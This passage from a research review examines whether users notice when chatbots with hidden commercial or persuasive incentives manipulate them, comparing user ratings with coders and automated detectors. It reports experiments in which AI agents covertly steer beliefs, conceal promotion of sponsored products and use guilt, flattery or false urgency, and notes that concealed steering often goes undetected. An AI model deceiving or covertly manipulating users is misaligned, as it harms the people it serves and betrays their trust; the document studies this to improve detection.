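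| Emotions: people who mentioned ulterior motives | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The figures for switching come from the paper's results section. The abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for the neutral agent in the decisions about money, but the manipulative agents did far more harm by either figure.

The study measured helpfulness and did not ask about manipulation. Sabour and colleagues interpret the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the agents' intent. But a user can find an agent helpful and still suspect its motives. In the money group whose agent used tactics, 78.9% found it helpful and 28.9% mentioned ulterior motives. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few people must have done both.

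The comments about ulterior motives are better evidence because nobody had suggested the idea to participants. In the decisions about money, nobody with the neutral agent made such a comment. Because d′ can't be calculated when a rate is exactly zero, analysts usually add half a response to each count. With about 39 people in each group, that gives a d′ of roughly 1.2 for the agent with only a hidden incentive and 1.7 for the one that also used tactics. Both are much higher than the 0.27 in the invented example, even though far fewer people reported anything. People who volunteer a suspicion probably feel it strongly, so false alarms are rare, but many others may have had doubts they didn't mention.

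These estimates are very rough, because 13.2% of such a small group is about five people. For emotional decisions, the differences between the agents could easily be due to chance (*p* = .41). For money decisions, the list of tactics seems to have made the agent easier to suspect without making it better at steering people, but that difference is also based on only a few participants.

### Advertising inside chatbot answers

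Search pages usually put advertisements in their own box, but when a chatbot works one into its answer, users have to tell a paid recommendation from an ordinary one. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, also titled *Ads that Talk Back*, gave 179 people a chatbot running on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5. Some participants got no advertisements, some got unlabelled ones, and some got answers with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. The researchers said the study was about the chatbot's personality, and asked about advertising and manipulation only after participants had rated its answers.

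The chatbot mentioned advertised products nearly eight times per conversation on average. In the groups that got advertisements, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." About half of those who got the "Sponsored" link did not notice it. The GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled advertisements was rated the most credible and helpful, ahead of the version with no advertisements, although each group had only about 30 people.

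When the researchers raised the subject, participants in every group worried that advertising in chatbot responses would be manipulative, including those who had seen no ads. If a researcher explains a hidden practice before asking whether it is manipulative, participants' answers show what they think of the practice but not whether they had noticed it.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested newer models. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. The software had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books had benefited. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named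 that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
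| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books and hid that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Low scores mostly came from people who hadn't noticed any bias. Only 22.3% of people who used the openly promotional chatbot reported any, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. For the chatbot that hid its promotion, the figures were 14.6% and 68.0%.

The chatbot with neutral descriptions gives an approximate false-alarm rate. When its users reported bias, 37.6% of the books they named were sponsored. Dividing the average detection score of 3.6% by that figure implies that just under 10% of them reported bias. With that false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.5 for the promotional chatbot and 0.25 for the one that concealed its promotion. But the chatbot with neutral descriptions still showed sponsored books first, so some of its users' reports were justified. A truly neutral chatbot might have drawn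 fewer reports, which would make both values of d′ somewhat higher.

The concealed version was also less persuasive than the open one, but it still sold far more sponsored books than neutral descriptions did. The tactics most closely associated with a sponsored choice were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly, which may partly explain why so few people noticed. A user can spot gushing praise in a single message, but has to compare several descriptions to see that the chatbot has undersold the alternatives.

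The labels roughly doubled the detection score but did not significantly reduce sales. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to bias in the chatbot's recommendations. Some may also have thought that disclosed promotion is not biased. The question combined "bias" with "promotional steering", so a "no" could mean that a participant missed the promotion or accepted it.

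The researchers also offered participants $1 in place of their book, both before and after revealing which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points after the reveal in all three groups with a promotional chatbot, including the one with labels, but most people who had wanted to keep their book still did.

### A question that changes behaviour

People can also miss an influence because it doesn't look like persuasion. For example, the flossing question that Williams and colleagues asked students raised reported flossing but got low ratings for persuasive intent. Those ratings were not exactly mistaken, since a survey question can change behaviour even if nobody means it to. Asking people about intent will miss that kind of influence however observant they are.

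In that first experiment, a sponsor with an obvious interest made students wary. Later experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that students also needed spare attention to become wary. In one, 191 students answered a question about eating fatty food and later chose between cookies and rice cakes in what they thought was a taste test. Some had to count their own blinks while reading the question. The table shows how many chose cookies.

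| Question about fatty food | Full attention | Counting blinks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 73.9% |
| Question alone | 37.0% | 44.1% |
| Question sponsored by organic food growers | 78.3% | 39.5% |

Students who saw the sponsor's name while paying full attention ate roughly as if nobody had asked them anything. Distracted students behaved as if no sponsor had been named. In a separate check with 28 students, 79% of the distracted ones could pick the sponsor's name from a list, compared with 86% of the others. The distracted students had apparently read the name without drawing any conclusion from it. Dana might also know that a company runs her chatbot and never think about what the company wants while she is comparing repair bills.

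The experiment also measured suspicion without asking the students about it. After the taste test, they sorted words into good and bad as fast as they could, and the list included "suspicious", "manipulate" and "coerce". Among students who had paid full attention, those who had seen the sponsor responded to these words faster than those who had seen only the question (an average of 0.94 seconds versus 1.12), presumably because the idea of manipulation was already on their minds.

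A chatbot researcher could use the same task straight after a conversation, before asking about manipulation, since asking would reveal the study's purpose. The task would be better for comparing groups than for judging individuals, because reaction times are noisy. It also can't show whether a person suspects the chatbot, its maker or the researcher.

### Do warnings improve discrimination or only raise suspicion?

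Warnings change ratings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested two kinds of warning with a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no warning, another saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label along with the chatbot's aim and actual instructions.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and instructions |
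|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| "Tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |

The group with no disclosure scored above the midpoint for persuasion knowledge, so many of them seem to have noticed the aim that the chatbot was supposed to hide. This aim was probably easier to notice than those in the other studies, because the chatbot argued for one policy throughout and the researchers presented the conversation as campaign outreach. Even among people who had read the chatbot's instructions, most did not call it manipulative.

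The same study, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, shows why false alarms matter even for a simple question about memory. At the end, it asked participants which disclosures they had seen. Of those who had seen only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but so did 29.5% of those who had seen no label. Nearly everyone knew they had been talking to an AI, and some probably inferred that there had been a label. Only 79.1% of the third group remembered the disclosure of the chatbot's aim, but just 1.4% of those who had seen only the AI label falsely remembered one. Participants therefore did slightly better with the disclosure of the aim in terms of d′ (about 3.0, compared with 2.6 for the AI label), even though its hit rate was lower.

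It is harder to say whether warnings help people recognise manipulation. In another experiment by Williams and colleagues, some students read a summary of research on how questions about intentions can change behaviour. All the students then read about Teach for America, which places graduates in schools, and most were asked whether they would join. Those who had read the summary rated the question's persuasive intent at 5.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.77 for those who had read about something else. Among the students who were asked the question, 13.2% of those who had read the summary requested more information about the programme, compared with 34.2% of those who hadn't. Among students who weren't asked, 11.4% did.

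In each of these experiments, and in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the warning was true. Nobody was warned about a harmless question or an honest chatbot, so the results can't show whether people became better at spotting influence or just more suspicious. There is reason for caution, because Daiku and colleagues' invented warning about white letters on a black background raised ratings of manipulative intent for a harmless design.

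The next table shows how the two possibilities would differ. In both, a warning raises reports of manipulation by a steering agent from 40% to 60%, so researchers couldn't distinguish them without also testing an honest agent.

| Invented example | Steering agent: report manipulation | Honest agent: report manipulation | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40% | 30% | 0.27 |
| Warning that only raises suspicion | 60% | 49% | 0.28 |
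| Warning that improves discrimination | 60% | 30% | 0.78 |

A warning that only raises suspicion might still protect people if most of the chatbots they used were steering them. If only one in ten were, about 13% of users' accusations would be correct without the warning and 12% with it, and many people would reject good advice. Even the better warning would raise the share of correct accusations only to 18%, because users would still wrongly accuse many honest chatbots.

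To find out which kind of warning they have, researchers could randomly assign people to a steering agent or an honest one and show half of each group the same general warning. With 250 people in each of the four groups, about as many as in each group in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, they could usually distinguish a d′ of 0.78 from one of 0.27.

The live tags in that experiment would need a different test. They encourage people to look harder, but the interface also took them directly from the chatbot's plan for each reply, so a user could learn that a reply was manipulative just by reading the tag. To see whether users were also judging the replies themselves, researchers could put false tags on an honest agent's messages and check whether its ratings fell just as far.

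## Do users' ratings agree with outside codes of the same conversations?

When De Freitas and colleagues asked readers about farewell messages, the average ratings matched the researchers' classification. This doesn't show whether users and coders agree about individual conversations. To find out, a researcher would have to collect ratings from a few hundred users, have coders score the same conversations, and calculate the correlation.

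Three of the studies described earlier collected both users' ratings and transcript codes, but none settles how closely the two agree. *The Hidden Puppet Master* asked users how manipulative their conversational partner was, and annotators coded some of the transcripts, but the paper reports no correlation between the ratings and the codes. Akbulut and colleagues asked about objectivity, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* asked about good intentions, but the main analyses in both papers analyze these answers separately from the codes. The three studies do provide evidence on how transcript codes relate to users' beliefs and on how reliable the codes are. That reliability limits how strongly the codes could be expected to correlate with users' ratings.

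### What a direct test needs

Users and coders have to judge the same conversation without knowing each other's answers. A coder who knows which agents had hidden incentives may find more cues in those agents' messages, and so may a coder who has read the user's complaints. The question and the codebook should also cover the same thing. If users rate whether the agent had a hidden incentive while coders count appeals to guilt, a low correlation might only mean that agents can pursue an incentive without using guilt.

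The researcher should then calculate the correlation within each condition, that is, among users who talked to the same version of the agent. The invented figures below show why.

| Conversation | Agent | Cues the coder found | User's manipulation rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest | 0 | 2 |
| B | Honest | 1 | 3 |
| C | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| D | Honest | 2 | 2 |
| **Average** | **Honest** | **1** | **2** |
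| E | Steering | 4 | 4 |
| F | Steering | 5 | 5 |
| G | Steering | 5 | 3 |
| H | Steering | 6 | 4 |
| **Average** | **Steering** | **5** | **4** |

On average, the users' ratings agree with the outside codes, because the steering agent used more cues and got higher ratings. The correlation across all eight conversations is .77, which is high. But among the four users of the steering agent, the correlation is zero. The users in conversations F and G saw the same number of cues and gave ratings two points apart. The users in E and H gave the same rating, although their transcripts differed by two cues. The honest agent's users show the same pattern.

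Covariance, which measures how far two scores rise and fall together, splits neatly into two parts:

covariance across all conversations = average covariance within conditions + covariance between the conditions' averages.

In the table, the first part is 0 and the second is 2, so the whole correlation of .77 comes from the gap between the two agents. A researcher can remove that gap by subtracting each condition's average from its scores before correlating them.

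Smaller gaps also produce a correlation. Suppose users' manipulation ratings are half a standard deviation higher for a steering agent than for an honest one, and the coder's scores separate the two agents almost completely. With groups of equal size, the correlation across all conversations will be about *d* / √(*d*² + 4), where *d* is the gap in users' ratings in standard deviations. For a *d* of 0.5, that is .24, even if ratings and scores are uncorrelated within each group.

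Which correlation matters depends on how the ratings will be used. A regulator ranking twenty chatbots needs each chatbot's average rating to agree with its average outside code. A company looking for the worst conversations with its one chatbot needs ratings and codes to agree within a condition, and an overall correlation of .77 could badly mislead it. Two agents are also very few for a test of averages, since any difference between them, such as a gloomier tone, could give the more manipulative one higher ratings.

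Correlations within a condition can be measured only if the codes vary between conversations. If an agent follows its instructions so closely that every transcript contains five cues, the codes can't correlate with users' ratings. A test therefore needs an agent whose behaviour differs a fair amount from one conversation to the next.

### A study that collected both

*The Hidden Puppet Master* comes closest to meeting these conditions. Its 1,035 participants, from the US and the UK, each chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. About a third talked to an agent told to stay neutral and present both sides. The others talked to an agent with a hidden incentive, which was harmful for half of them and prosocial for the other half. Within each of these groups, half the agents also tailored their replies to a profile of the participant's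 personality, values and circumstances.

There were five kinds of hidden incentive: making users dependent on the AI, putting productivity ahead of wellbeing, extracting personal data, selling things, and shaping people's beliefs about a subject. Each had a harmful and a prosocial version. For example, an agent designed to deepen a lonely user's dependence might offer to be "the one place you come to", while a prosocial one would offer support and leave the user free to look elsewhere.

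Agents with a hidden incentive could also use manipulative tactics. Before each reply, the software randomly drew three tactics from a list of 17: one emotional (such as guilt or flattery), one attentional (such as scarcity or default options) and one social (such as appeals to authority or popularity). The agent used one of the three or none, and recorded its choice.

Harmful incentives moved people's beliefs significantly more than prosocial ones. Tailoring made no detectable difference with either kind of incentive (*d* below 0.12). The neutral agent that used profiles moved beliefs by an average of −0.50 points out of 100, statistically equivalent to no change. The neutral agent without profiles moved them by 3.45 points, which was significant on one test (*p* = .030) but not quite significant on another (*p* = .056).

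After the conversation, participants rated how manipulative the agent had been. The paper includes the question but reports no results for it, not even an average for each kind of agent. Readers can't tell whether participants rated the harmful agents as more manipulative than the neutral ones, or whether individual ratings matched the transcripts.

The study's human codes cover only 17 conversations, which would have been too few to answer the second question anyway. In a sample of that size, a correlation of .30 between users' ratings and the annotators' scores would have a 95% confidence interval of about −.21 to .68, which includes both no relationship and a strong one.

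The agents' own records already contain a larger set of codes. In each of the roughly 690 conversations with a hidden incentive, the agent recorded its choice of tactic for every reply. A researcher could count the tactics in each conversation and correlate the count with the user's rating. The count would be imperfect, because an agent may record "scarcity" but mention it too mildly for any reader to notice, or record nothing and still write something manipulative. A human coder would need to check a good sample.

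The researchers have released their dataset. If it includes the ratings and the tactic records, another team could do this analysis without recruiting participants. With about 170 people in each condition, the analysis would have an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of about .21 within a single condition.

### Detectors and belief shift

The best-known result in *The Hidden Puppet Master* is about automated scores and belief change, not users' ratings. The researchers ran prompts from four earlier automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the conversations, and compared the results with the size of each user's belief shift. None of the methods correlated well with it. They conclude that models can learn to detect manipulative strategies, but that the strategies don't predict how much people change their minds.

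The correlation between detectors and belief shift doesn't show whether users and coders agree, because a belief shift is separate from a judgement about the agent, as Dana's example showed. The correlation could be the same whether users' ratings matched the detectors closely or not at all.

The finding is also weaker evidence against the detectors than it seems. The researchers used the absolute size of the belief shift, so a user who moved 20 points away from the agent's aim counted the same as one who moved 20 points towards it. The detectors were also built for quite different material. One was developed on film dialogue, another on courtroom transcripts, and a third on simulated agents that had to choose between being useful and being truthful, so they may have missed much of what a polite adviser does to steer someone.

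In a more direct test, the researchers had four language models predict each user's final rating from the conversation, the belief statement and the initial rating. Correlations between the predicted and actual changes ranged from .38 to .46, and GPT-4o did best when given no other information about the user. Adding the user's demographics and personality scores helped one model slightly and made little difference to the others.

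GPT-4o's predictions were still off by 14 points on average. Its average predicted shift was too small (2.0 points, when the true figure was 3.3), while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 were too large (5.5 and 6.1). The paper's conclusion that the models systematically underestimate the shifts therefore doesn't hold for two of the four.

These correlations may overstate how much a transcript reveals about what happened in the user's mind, because the initial rating could account for part of them. People who start near one end of a scale tend to end up nearer the middle, partly because their first answer contained some random error. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the initial and final ratings each had a standard deviation of 27, a program that never read the conversation and predicted a final rating of 50 for everyone would get a correlation of 22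 / (2 × 27), or .41, between predicted and actual changes.

The models may still have learned something from the conversations, but a fair test would show how well they predict without the conversations. Researchers could avoid the problem by using the same models to predict users' manipulation ratings. Users don't rate an agent before meeting it, so the models would have no initial rating to use, and a correlation of .40 would be much more impressive.

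### Cues in Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to code far more conversations than a team of human readers could. The model checked each of the chatbot's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making users doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers chose these cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

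The judge covered only the public policy experiments, where the chatbot argued for or against proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had the same covert goal but was told not to deceive or invent misinformation.

The percentage of replies that contain cues is a poor guide to any one conversation. Participants exchanged at least five messages with the chatbot. If cues were spread randomly across replies, about 16% of five-reply conversations with the openly instructed chatbot would contain no cues, and about 37% of those with the other chatbot would contain at least one. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would change these figures, but the chatbot's instructions are still a poor substitute for reading what it wrote to a particular person.

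The large difference in cues didn't lead to a large difference in outcomes. In the public policy experiments, both versions of the chatbot persuaded people more than information cards did on several measures, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the finance experiments, the version with instructions to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards, though not at reversing beliefs or getting people to invest their bonus. In the health experiments, it was better at reversing beliefs.

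The researchers also correlated the presence of each cue in individual conversations with four outcomes: whether a belief grew stronger, whether it flipped, whether the participant agreed in principle to act (by signing a petition, for instance), and whether the participant committed money. Appeals to fear or guilt correlated with less change in the direction the chatbot pushed. Maligning others and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more change in belief. The researchers treated this analysis as exploratory and didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested.

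Such correlations don't show what effect the cues had, because users also affect what the chatbot writes. A chatbot may appeal to fear because the user is already resisting, so the appeal may result from failed persuasion rather than cause it. The study provides some support for this, since cue rates rose under both sets of instructions when simulated users replaced real ones. The researchers attributed the rise to differences in how real and simulated people converse.

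The mixed pattern is still a reason to be careful about adding cues into a total. Two transcripts with one cue each get the same total, even if one contains an appeal to guilt and the other a remark that makes the user distrust official information. If users resent guilt trips but don't notice the other kind of remark, their ratings will reflect only the guilt trips. Correlating ratings with each cue separately would show this, but a correlation with the total could be close to zero.

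Participants rated the chatbot, and the main results compare these ratings across topics. People in the health experiments found it less knowledgeable, helpful, enjoyable and engaging, and more repetitive, than people in the finance and policy experiments did. The judge didn't code the health or finance conversations, so these differences can't be compared with differences in cues.

The public policy experiments would allow a closer test. If they were about as large as the others, roughly 2,000 of their participants talked to the chatbot, and each could say whether it had given "a balanced and objective perspective". Researchers could correlate those answers with the cues in each conversation, although a one-sided chatbot isn't necessarily manipulative. However, participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. Someone who had just given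 away money on its advice might be reluctant to call it biased.

### Users who saw the codes

Researchers can also show users the codes and ask whether they agree. In interviews before the main experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 12 people chatted with a manipulative agent whose replies were tagged with the type of pressure they used. A moderator then went back through the conversation with them and asked about the tagged messages. Nobody rejected a tag outright, and several people said the tags matched what they had already sensed. One described having "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how."

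This is encouraging, but the test was lenient. The participants were acquaintances of the researchers or people those acquaintances had suggested, and the early version of the agent was fairly blatant. Participants also saw each tag before giving their opinion, and it is much easier to accept a label than to come up with one. The interviews couldn't show how many untagged messages the participants would have objected to if asked.

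The main experiment gives limited evidence of how codes relate to users' answers within a single condition. Coders sorted the messages of the 238 participants who received warnings into types of response. The more of a participant's messages showed no resistance, the further their belief tended to move towards the agent's aim (*r* = .28). Participants who more often expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger tended to move less (*r* = −.22), as did those who disputed the content of the advice (*r* = −.13).

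In a transcript, users come closest to saying that they think the agent is trying to manipulate them when they challenge its motives. How often they did this had no clear relationship with how far their beliefs moved towards the agent's aim (*r* = −.08), but users who did it more often tended to change their beliefs less in either direction (*r* = −.15). Few users ever accused the agent of anything, which makes a strong correlation unlikely. The researchers compared these messages with belief shift but not with the ratings of good intentions, so the analysis doesn't show whether the users who accused the agent also rated it badly.

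The study could support a more direct comparison. The agent's plans also cover the conversations of the 250 participants who saw no warnings, so someone could count the planned tactics in each of those conversations and check whether users gave lower ratings for good intentions when more tactics were planned.

### How far coders agree with one another

When two coders disagree about a transcript, a user can't agree with both. The table gives the figures for coder agreement from the studies in this section and for the companion apps.

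| Study | What they coded | Who they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Whether a reply to a goodbye was manipulative | Two researchers | Alpha of .91 or higher |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | Whether the agent pursued its hidden incentive | Trained annotators | Alpha of .80 |
| *The Hidden Puppet Master* | How manipulative the agent was | Trained annotators | Alpha of .61 |
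| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | Manipulation in 100 of the agent's replies | Two researchers | Kappa of .352 to .486 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | The same 100 replies | A language model and the researchers | Kappa of .010 to .106 |
| *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* | How users responded to the agent | Three researchers | Alpha of .82 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight cues, in clear cases | A language model and experts | 94.8% correct |
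| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight cues, in difficult cases | A language model and two people | 57.3% correct |

Coders agreed well when the behaviour was obvious, such as a companion refusing to let someone leave or a user writing "Provide citations." They agreed much less about subtle advisers. One of the 17 listed tactics is an appeal to authority, illustrated by an agent saying that leading Harvard researchers recommend the option it is promoting. Whether that is manipulation or useful information depends partly on whether the researchers exist, which coders can't tell from the transcript.

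Some of the disagreement may also be about which label to use. The list separates a "bandwagon" appeal (something is popular) from a "peer threat" (everyone in your field is doing it and you don't want to be left behind). Two coders could agree that a reply is manipulative but label it differently, which would lower their agreement about tactics without affecting a count of manipulative replies.

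*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* took its tags from the agent's own plans because the language model performed poorly. Outside researchers can't see such plans for a company's chatbot, so they need human coders or a better classifier.

The judge used by Akbulut and colleagues did far better on clear cases. The difficult cases came from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and included no obviously innocent ones, so the judge's accuracy in ordinary conversations is probably higher than 57.3% but lower than its accuracy on clear cases. That accuracy matters a good deal for the result on the chatbot that had no instructions to manipulate. The judge checked each reply for eight cues. If it wrongly detected each cue in just 1% of clean replies, it would flag about 8% of them, which is close to the 8.8% it actually flagged. The 30.3% figure is much too high for errors at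 that rate to explain.

### How unreliable measurements shrink a correlation

Random error in either measurement pulls the observed correlation towards zero, by the formula given earlier for single questions. Suppose the true correlation between users' perceptions and the manipulation in their transcripts is .50. The annotators' manipulation scores in *The Hidden Puppet Master* have a reliability of .61. Assume that the users' answers to a single question have a reliability of .60. The researcher would then see

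.50 × √(.61 × .60) ≈ .30.

Even if the true correlation were a perfect 1, the observed one would be only about .60.

The next table applies the formula to other combinations, keeping the true correlation at .50. The .88 is the alpha of Campbell's six items in Jansen's thesis, and using it here assumes that a version for chatbots would be equally reliable. The .42 is the midpoint of the kappas for the two researchers in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, and the .06 is the midpoint of those for the language model in the same paper.

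| Source of the codes, with reliability | One question (.60) | Six items (.88) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (.06) | .09 | .11 |
| One coder, subtle agent (.42) | .25 | .30 |
| One trained annotator (.61) | .30 | .37 |
| Average of three trained annotators (.82) | .35 | .43 |

The first row may help explain why the detectors did not correlate with belief shift. If the four detectors were as poor as the language model in that row, they would have correlated with almost nothing, however strongly manipulation affected users. The kappas are only a rough guide to the reliability of conversation scores, because they measure agreement about single replies. Errors partly cancel out when a coder adds up a whole conversation, so conversation scores could be more reliable than the table assumes.

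Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the true correlation from an observed one. Dividing an observed correlation of .30 by √(.61 × .60) gives an estimate of .50. This estimate depends on the reliabilities used. If the reliability of the users' question were .40 instead of .60, the same observed correlation would imply a true correlation of .61, and if it were .80, a true correlation of .43. The annotators' reliability of .61 is also uncertain, since it comes from 17 conversations. Careful researchers would report the uncorrected correlation first, then the corrected one for a range of plausible reliabilities.

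The correction also accounts only for random error. If users and coders both give an agent worse scores because it is gloomy, their scores will agree for a reason unrelated to manipulation, and the correction will make that agreement look even stronger.

Collecting more conversations makes the estimated correlation more precise but doesn't bring it closer to .50. About 320 conversations would give a margin of error of roughly ±.10 around an observed correlation of .30. Raising the correlation requires more reliable measurements. Researchers can have a third coder read the same transcript, but each conversation has only one user, so the only way to make that user's rating more reliable is to ask more than one question.

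## Why might users and outside coders disagree, and how could that be tested?

More questions and better codebooks would reduce the random error in users' ratings and transcript codes, but the two could still disagree. A user like Dana is thinking about her own decision while she talks to the chatbot, and she may like the chatbot or distrust all AI. A coder has more time, often has a list of tactics, and sometimes knows the hidden incentive. Users and coders may also be answering different questions. These explanations could all be partly right, but they predict different results if researchers change what users and coders know or have to do.

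### Too busy to think about motives

Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, compared a salesperson's customers with people who only observed the sale. They expected the customers to be less suspicious, even though their money is at stake, because a customer who has to listen, answer and weigh up the product has little attention to spare.

Campbell and Kirmani's account has two steps, according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. People first form an impression almost automatically, so a salesperson who compliments them seems nice. They then correct that impression if they think of another motive for the compliment, such as a commission. This correction takes effort, so a busy person may never make it.

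The experiments varied how easily a motive came to mind by changing when the salesperson complimented the customer. Before a purchase, a compliment could obviously help make the sale, and both busy customers and unoccupied observers were suspicious. After the purchase, the salesperson had less to gain, and customers rated the salesperson as more sincere than observers did. People's suspicious thoughts and inferences about motives statistically explained these differences.

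Busy customers became more suspicious if something unrelated to the sale had first made them think of persuaders' motives, but reminders of persuasion tactics in general did not have this effect. Priming with ideas unrelated to persuasion could stop even observers from using their persuasion knowledge.

If the same is true of chatbots, users and coders should agree about an agent that begs people to stay but disagree about a polite adviser with a hidden incentive. When they disagree, the coders could be wrong. A compliment after a purchase can be sincere, so the observers may have been too suspicious rather than the customers too trusting.

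Evidence from real shops counts against this explanation. *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (Main, 2004) reports a field experiment in which shoppers responded badly to flattery both before and after a purchase. In the published version, according to Florida State University (2007), clerks at a sunglasses kiosk flattered some of 102 shoppers before the purchase and some afterwards, and only chatted with the rest. These customers were suspicious even though they had a purchase to think about. Chatbot users can also pause and reread, which is hard to do at a sales counter.

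Users may miss things because they are busy. To test this explanation, researchers could have some readers do arithmetic while they read a transcript, as Daiku and colleagues did with an advertisement. If the explanation is right, these distracted readers should give ratings similar to the users' ratings. Users who reread their own conversation, before anyone mentions an incentive, should give ratings closer to those of undistracted readers.

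### Distrust of AI in general

Main calls the shoppers' reaction a "sinister attribution error", meaning they were more suspicious of others' motives than the situation warranted. Some users may be similarly over-suspicious of every chatbot.

Distrust lowers the correlation between users' ratings and coders' scores only if it varies between users. If it added one point to every user's rating, the average rating would rise but the correlation would stay the same. Suppose instead that distrust accounts for half of the variation in ratings among users of the same agent and is unrelated to what the agent wrote. A correlation that would otherwise be .50 would then be .50 × √.5, or about .35. Adding questions wouldn't restore it, because distrust would affect the answers to all of them.

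However, most participants in chatbot studies don't seem very distrustful. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, 72% of participants used AI frequently or daily, and participants' average trust in the information it gave was moderate to high. General distrust could explain high manipulation ratings for an honest agent, but it can't explain why users give low ratings to a manipulative one.

If distrust of AI explains the disagreement, users' attitudes to AI before the conversation should predict their ratings of honest and steering agents about equally well. Researchers have to measure those attitudes in advance, because attitudes measured only at the end would partly reflect the effects of the experiment. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, participants trusted AI assistants in general less after the debriefing than at the start, whether or not they had seen warnings.

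### What coders know

Coders who are given a list of tactics learn what to look for, and also that there is probably something to find. In one study, Kirmani and Zhu had students think about either duties or hopes before seeing a camera advertisement. Those who thought about duties said they had been more suspicious beforehand (4.80 out of 7, compared with 4.22). They found the ambiguous advertisement more deceptive, but they felt no more involved and wrote down no more thoughts in total. People on their guard can apparently see more manipulation in the same text without thinking harder about it. A coder's instructions might have a similar effect.

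Coders can disagree about what counts as manipulation even when they have a list of techniques. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) had five students read dialogues from reality television, decide whether each contained manipulation, and choose the techniques from a list. Their agreement was only moderate (kappa = .429). The two researchers who coded replies for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* agreed about as closely. De Freitas and colleagues agreed far more closely about replies to farewells, and excluded the few they disagreed on from their analysis.

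Knowing the incentive may matter more than having a list of tactics, since Campbell and Kirmani found that thinking about motives raised suspicion but thinking about tactics did not. The debriefing in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* showed that learning an agent's aim also changes what users think. If coders' knowledge explains the disagreement, readers who see only the transcript should rate it about as manipulative as users do, and readers who also learn the incentive should rate it as more manipulative.

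### Liking the agent

People tend to trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants gave an average trust rating of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their opinion, and 4.56 to one that opposed it. Three participants called the opposing chatbot pushy or rigid. Disagreement could raise a manipulation rating even though it isn't manipulation. Users might also overlook much of a chatbot's steering if it agrees with them about everything else.

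People can also keep liking a flatterer after they notice the motive. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* describes research in which people discounted a compliment because the flatterer obviously wanted something, but kept some of their first, favourable reaction. A user who sees through a chatbot's flattery might therefore still rate the chatbot kindly.

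An outside coder reads the compliment without receiving it, and may judge both the chatbot and the user more harshly. Across seven main and six supplementary studies with 4,612 people in all, Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024) found that observers often thought leaders who granted favours to flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery. But observers aren't neutral either. In a study by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, summarised by HKUST (2016), people had conflicting emotions just from witnessing a salesperson's sincere compliment to another customer.

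In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the live warnings lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was (*d* = 0.85) much more than ratings of how capable it was (*d* = 0.52). If every rating simply reflected how much participants liked the chatbot, both should have fallen about equally. Participants evidently distinguished the chatbot's character from the quality of its advice, at least to some extent.

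Researchers shouldn't use ratings of how much people like a chatbot as a substitute for asking whether they felt manipulated. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people talked to a chatbot that tried to change their moral judgements and to a control chatbot. Participants found the two about equally likeable and convincing, and the researchers concluded that participants were unaware of the influence. But participants could have noticed that a chatbot was pushing a view and still liked the chatbot.

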